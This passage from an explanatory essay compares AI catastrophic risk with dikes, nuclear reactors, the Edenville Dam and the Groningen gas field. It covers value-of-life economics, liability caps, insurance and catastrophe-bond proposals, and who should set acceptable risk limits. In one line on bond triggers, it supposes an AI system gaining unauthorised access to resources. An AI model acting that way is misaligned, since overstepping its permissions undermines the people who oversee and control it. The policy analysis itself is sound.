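Unlimited money would raise this person's satisfaction only from 0.86 to 1, which isn't enough to compensate for a 14% chance of death. (The earlier function has no upper limit, so a finite payment could compensate for even a 50% risk.) So when the risk of death is high enough, willingness to accept may have no finite value, and a cost-benefit analysis that uses it can't produce an answer.

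For small risks, the table shows almost no gap, so limited wealth can't explain a ratio of five. People may mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, or they may be giving up something money can't replace.

Analysts have good reasons to keep using willingness to pay for small risks. US workers who change jobs show no statistically significant gap between the extra pay they get for taking on danger and the pay they give up to avoid it. These workers have real money at stake, whereas people answering a survey can name a huge sum as a protest. The usual $10 million value of a statistical life also comes largely from wage studies, so it already measures what people accept for taking on risk. If a company had to pay everyone the amount they would accept, one person who refused every offer could stop any dam or reactor.

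Viscusi's survey on terrorism, disaster and traffic deaths gives only mixed support for a premium on deaths that people cause.

Wage evidence is weaker for AI in that miners agree to their jobs and can quit, while people threatened by an AI catastrophe can neither refuse the risk nor leave it. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, an analyst could value a statistical life at $10 million and check whether the conclusion changes at five times that. No such multiplier is reliable when the risk is several percent, and the disagreement is then more about whether people consented to the risk than about how to price it.

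### Why companies spend too little on safety

The Dutch pay for their dikes mostly through taxes. A reactor's owner buys its backup generators and passes the cost on to customers or shareholders, so a regulator can order more safety without asking voters for money. Spending on reactor safety therefore partly reflects what a regulator could impose on the industry, which makes it weaker evidence than a dike budget of what the public would willingly pay.

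The best level of safety is the same whoever pays, as long as the payer counts the whole loss. But a company will count only the part of the loss that it would have to pay itself. Under van Dantzig's rule, a company that counts half the loss stops spending on safety at twice the failure probability it would accept if it counted the whole loss.

Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets could cause an accident costing $1 trillion. It can lose at most a twentieth of the damage, so by this rule it stops spending when the risk is still twenty times too high. A precaution that costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of the accident by half a percentage point would prevent $5 billion of damage on average, but would save the company only $250 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay what a court would order. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example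 of an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages would bankrupt its developer, the developer has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets any larger.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both grown enormously since, might have had to raise the money from investors, and several smaller developers would probably have gone bankrupt. No company could pay for a disaster as costly as COVID-19.

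Even a company that could pay has reasons to underinvest in safety. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that competitors can use much of what one company learns about safety without sharing the cost. A bad accident at one company would also hurt the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did, so each company wants the others to be careful. The company that races hardest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. In a 2025 article, Trout judges that such distortions matter more than insolvency.

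A government can make companies pay before anything goes wrong. Jones suggests taxing AI chips and spending the money on safety research. This would work even for extinction, where lawsuits could not because nobody would be left to sue.

### How American reactor owners share the cost of an accident

Since 1957, the United States has used the Price-Anderson Act to deal with reactor owners who couldn't pay the damages they would owe after an accident. The act was meant partly to encourage private investment in nuclear power. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, accident victims are compensated from several layers of funding.

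1. Owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. For a site with one reactor, this cost about $1.1 million in 2025.
2. If the damage is greater, every owner in the scheme pays a share, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, that raises about $15 billion.
3. If that may not be enough, owners can owe another 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Once the money runs out, Congress has to decide whether to provide more.

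The total is a little over $16 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as self-insurance by the industry. Owners pay into it only after an accident, so each has a reason to worry about the others' reactors.

The industry also runs its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that when one utility did not heed the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

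After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, half of the $140 million available at the time. The American pool could not have covered the Fukushima accident, where compensation and decontamination have cost well over ¥10 trillion, several times the pool's size.

Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, objects that the cap on liability subsidises nuclear power by shifting risk to residents and taxpayers. If each reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of an accident costing $100 billion, a rough calculation suggests that the $84 billion above the cap might be worth $4.2 million per reactor per year. That is almost four times the insurance premium for a single-reactor site.

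European countries put public money into the system more openly. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the Paris Convention's layers of compensation as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

### Proposals to insure AI in the same way

Trout (2024) proposes copying three features of nuclear liability for AI events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. It would be exclusive, so they could claim only from the developer. It would also be capped at an amount well above what the developer could pay, and the developer would have to carry insurance to cover it. Trout doubts that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly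 make them cut back their activity.

Insurers would have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Trout expects them to model the causes and inspect the companies, as nuclear insurers do. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious reactor incident at about 1 in 400 a year, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. The worldwide rate of core damage has been about 1 in 1,900, which suggests that the insurers' figure was about five times too high and the government's about ten times too low, although a serious incident needn't involve core damage. The insurers' closer estimate is encouraging, but it comes from one industry, and Trout works for a company that insures AI.

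Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers sent companies long questionnaires that missed important details of their security. Insurers often set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security might save nothing. They also failed to foresee the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many premiums. Some insurers brought in lawyers early to keep evidence out of court, which reduced the companies' liability but didn't make an attack less likely.

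Trout replies that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic controls. Trout adds that even a crude premium that rises with the size of a company's operations would discourage excessive activity. That is fair, but such a premium gives a developer no reason to choose a safe way of training a model over a dangerous one.

Neither side expects private insurance to cover the worst cases. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) intends compulsory insurance to cover the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital can pay for. Extreme risks would hardly affect the premium, because they would bankrupt the insurer too. An insurer with $20 billion at stake in a $1 trillion disaster has reason to count only 2% of the loss when setting the premium.

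For larger losses, Weil suggests making every leading AI developer pay a share, as reactor owners do. But the American scheme covers 95 reactors, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers. Five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise $15 billion, and $200 billion each to raise $1 trillion.

Weil would also have courts award punitive damages for near misses. If there were 100 recognisable near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, and developers paid $10 billion for each near miss, their payments would equal the harm on average, and a large company could afford each one. This would not work for extinction. With a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, counting only Americans, there would have to be 68,000 near misses per catastrophe to keep each payment down to $50 billion.

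AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes investors as another source of money, through catastrophe bonds like those insurers use for hurricanes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a return of 10% to 14%. Five developers paying about $10 million each could then support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. Such a fund would be at most about a thirtieth the size of the American nuclear pool, although the proposal suggests the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

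Developers with better safety ratings would pay less, but the incentive is weak at this size. Halving the expected loss would halve the yearly payment, saving a developer about $5 million, while AI Frontiers estimates that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety and compliance. An AI disaster would probably also lower technology share prices, so investors would lose money on the bond when their other investments were falling.

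The contract also has to define a disaster, and an AI disaster is harder to recognise than a release of radiation. A court ruling is a reliable trigger but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources, can be established quickly but may not indicate a catastrophe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts similar disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

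*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends the nuclear model against the objection that AI is nothing like nuclear weapons, arguing that the model compares AI with civilian nuclear power stations. It concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear than those of nuclear accidents.

Ordinary insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

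### The Edenville Dam

The Edenville Dam in Michigan is an example of a strict standard applied to an owner who didn't pay to meet it. Boyce Hydro, a small private company, owned the dam and sold its electricity. For more than a decade the federal regulator, FERC, pressed the company to build larger spillways, because the existing ones could handle only about half of the probable maximum flood. The company said it couldn't afford them.

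FERC revoked the licence in September 2018. The company could no longer sell power from the dam, so it lost income that might have paid for repairs, but the dam still held back the lake. The state took over responsibility for the dam's safety, and its rules required the dam to withstand only about half of the probable maximum flood.

On 19 May 2020, the Edenville Dam failed after heavy rain, and the water destroyed the Sanford Dam downstream. About 10,000 people had to leave their homes. The flood caused roughly $200 million in damage, but nobody died. Independent investigators later found that loose sand in the embankment had suddenly lost its strength before the water reached the top of the embankment. Larger spillways would have kept the lake lower but would not have strengthened the sand.

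Boyce Hydro filed for bankruptcy about ten weeks after the failure. In 2023 a federal judge ordered one of its owners to pay the state about $120 million, but the state may have trouble collecting it. Restoring Edenville and three other dams on the same river system will cost roughly $400 million. The state is paying about half, and charges on lakeside property owners are expected to cover most of the rest. The public will therefore pay far more after the disaster than the owner spent to prevent it.

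Anyone who uses American dam standards as a benchmark for AI should distinguish the written standard from the safety people actually get. Edenville also shows that cancelling a dam's licence doesn't remove the hazard. If a government stopped an AI company from selling a dangerous model, someone would still have to secure or delete every copy.

### The Groningen gas field

In Groningen, both the companies and the state had plenty of money. Shell and ExxonMobil jointly owned the company that had extracted gas there since 1963. An official study concluded in 1993 that gas extraction could cause earthquakes, but production continued. In August 2012 a magnitude 3.6 earthquake, the strongest there up to that point, damaged many houses near the village of Huizinge.

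In January 2013 the Dutch mining regulator advised cutting gas production as quickly as possible, but production rose that year. In 2015 the government set a limit of 1 in 100,000 on each person's yearly chance of dying in an earthquake caused by the gas field, and temporarily allowed up to 1 in 10,000 in existing buildings. Production ended in October 2023, and a law closed the field permanently in 2024.

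The limit of 1 in 100,000 is the same as the basic Dutch limit for floods. The government neither tightened it because companies had caused the danger nor loosened it because the gas was valuable. The numerical standard carried over from a natural hazard to a man-made one, but only 22 years after the official study.

The earthquakes killed nobody directly, so a limit on deaths doesn't account for most of the harm. Thousands of households lived for years with cracked walls, unsettled claims and doubts about whether their homes were safe.

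Over the life of the field, the state received about €360 billion and the two oil companies about €65 billion. In 2023 the government announced a package of about €22 billion, or about 5% of those combined earnings, for repairs, stronger buildings and the region's future. The gas company has to pay for damage and strengthening, but the state shares the cost as a partner in the profits.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2023 that the state and the companies had ignored the interests of Groningen's residents. The state both regulated gas extraction and benefited most from it. A government that relies on AI companies for tax revenue or military strength could have a similar conflict of interest.

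### The growth and cures that AI might bring

Groningen gas heated Dutch homes for decades, and closing the field meant giving up that source of heat. Slowing AI would mean giving up more, since it could delay economic growth and medical treatments, whereas a dike mostly costs money.

Jones models this choice with a thought experiment in which advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If they are more risk-averse (2 or 3 on the usual scale, where logarithmic utility is 1), they should accept no more than 2%.

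A simpler calculation shows why the answer changes so much. Suppose AI immediately multiplies everyone's consumption by ten or a hundred, and a life at today's standard of living is worth 6.25 times its consumption, which matches the usual $10 million value of a life.

| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk for 10 times the consumption | For 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 42% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% |
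| 3 | 7.3% | 7.4% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, satisfaction has an upper limit, so becoming a hundred times richer is hardly better than becoming ten times richer. Jones's figures for risk-averse people are even lower because people would also get richer without AI, though more slowly.

Longer life is different, because it gives people more years to enjoy what they already have. Jones finds that if AI halved death rates, even people with a risk aversion of 3 should accept a risk of about 25%. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future at 1% a year. The value of a lifetime of equally good years is then proportional to 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01), or 50. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.01), or 66.7, so people could give up a quarter of their chance of survival and be no worse off.

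The same reasoning gives the cost of a delay. About 0.9% of Americans die each year, so if AI would halve that, waiting a year would cost each person a 0.45% chance of death, worth $45,000 at the usual value. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.45 percentage points. That is more than the whole risk on the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, but only about a seventh of it on the AI experts' 3%. (Most people who die in an ordinary year are old. If such a death costs 13 years of life on average and extinction would cost 40, the required cut falls to about 0.15 points.)

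Jones's result depends on treating a death from cancer and a death from AI as equally bad, as they are to someone who cares only about their own survival. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations should accept a much lower risk than 25%, however good the new medicines are. The calculation also assumes that the cures require the dangerous kind of AI. Jones raises the possibility of focusing on narrow systems for uses such as medical research, which might bring some of the benefit with less of the risk.

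A government can't remove the sea, but it can refuse to license a reactor, close a gas field or forbid a kind of AI. That option limits what safety research is worth. Suppose people would accept a risk of at most 2% in return for AI's benefits, AI would bring a 3% risk, and research could lower it to 1%. If companies will build AI regardless, the research is worth the full reduction of two percentage points, or $200,000 a person. But if the government can stop them, people would do without AI at 3%. The research would then let them have AI at a risk one point below the most they would accept, which is worth $100,000 a person.

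The higher figure is right if no government can stop AI development, and competition between states makes it hard for any one government to stop it. The lower figure also includes the benefits of AI, which a comparison with dikes leaves out.

### Who sets the limit

Jones's answers range from below 2% to 33%, depending on values that economists can't settle for everyone else. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, thought that in a democracy technical experts should only estimate risks, and the public's representatives should decide how much risk is acceptable. However, he did propose an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, because people already accept about that much risk in daily life.

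Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies now do both jobs. They criticize the companies for promising in their frameworks that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. In traditional engineering, by contrast, the strictest common class of protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

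They also accuse Google DeepMind of misusing the term "safety case". Engineers use it for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a safety limit for a particular use. DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set the limit itself. A dam owner who did the same could study the finished dam and then choose a permitted failure rate to match.

Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on military AI. They regard extinction as a speculative risk that companies cite, along with a race against China, to justify lower standards. Their argument therefore supports public limits on AI, but not spending as much to prevent extinction as society spends on dikes.

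They also simplify the history of dam and reactor standards. The Bureau of Reclamation wrote the guidelines for dams it owns, and appointed commissioners adopted the American reactor goals. The Dutch flood standards, which parliament put into law, fit Starr's ideal better. Still, a public agency answers to elected politicians and doesn't keep the money it saves by accepting more risk.

Developers have some good reasons for wanting flexible limits. They know their systems better than legislators do, and fixed rules can soon go out of date. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) adds that estimates for unprecedented catastrophes may give a very wide range instead of a clear line. It recommends adding safety margins and involving outsiders, and accepts "good, not perfect" thresholds. These are reasons to revise a limit often,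 but a regulator could do that too.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable, with input from trusted outsiders. At the same meeting, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on their own thresholds. Each company still decides which capabilities matter and what to do about them.

Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's Senate Bill 53 limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. That is less than $20,000 per death, compared with the usual $10 million. Victims can still sue for compensation. Schwarcz and Wolff defend the law's focus on reporting because insurers and regulators need the data.

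Congress has discussed going further. A House draft from June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July the draft's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act with members of both parties. The bill would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

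States are experimenting with private inspectors. Connecticut's new law lets the state approve up to five organisations to certify AI companies. A certificate would help a company in court but would not fully protect it. California rejected a bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits.

Weil objects that under such schemes the developer would typically choose and pay its own inspector. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly shopped for agencies that would give their securities good ratings. By contrast, Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when it was wrong. Weil therefore wants insurers to check AI companies too.

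An honest inspector can confirm that a developer has followed its own safety plan, but nobody can judge whether the plan is strict enough without a public limit on the risk.
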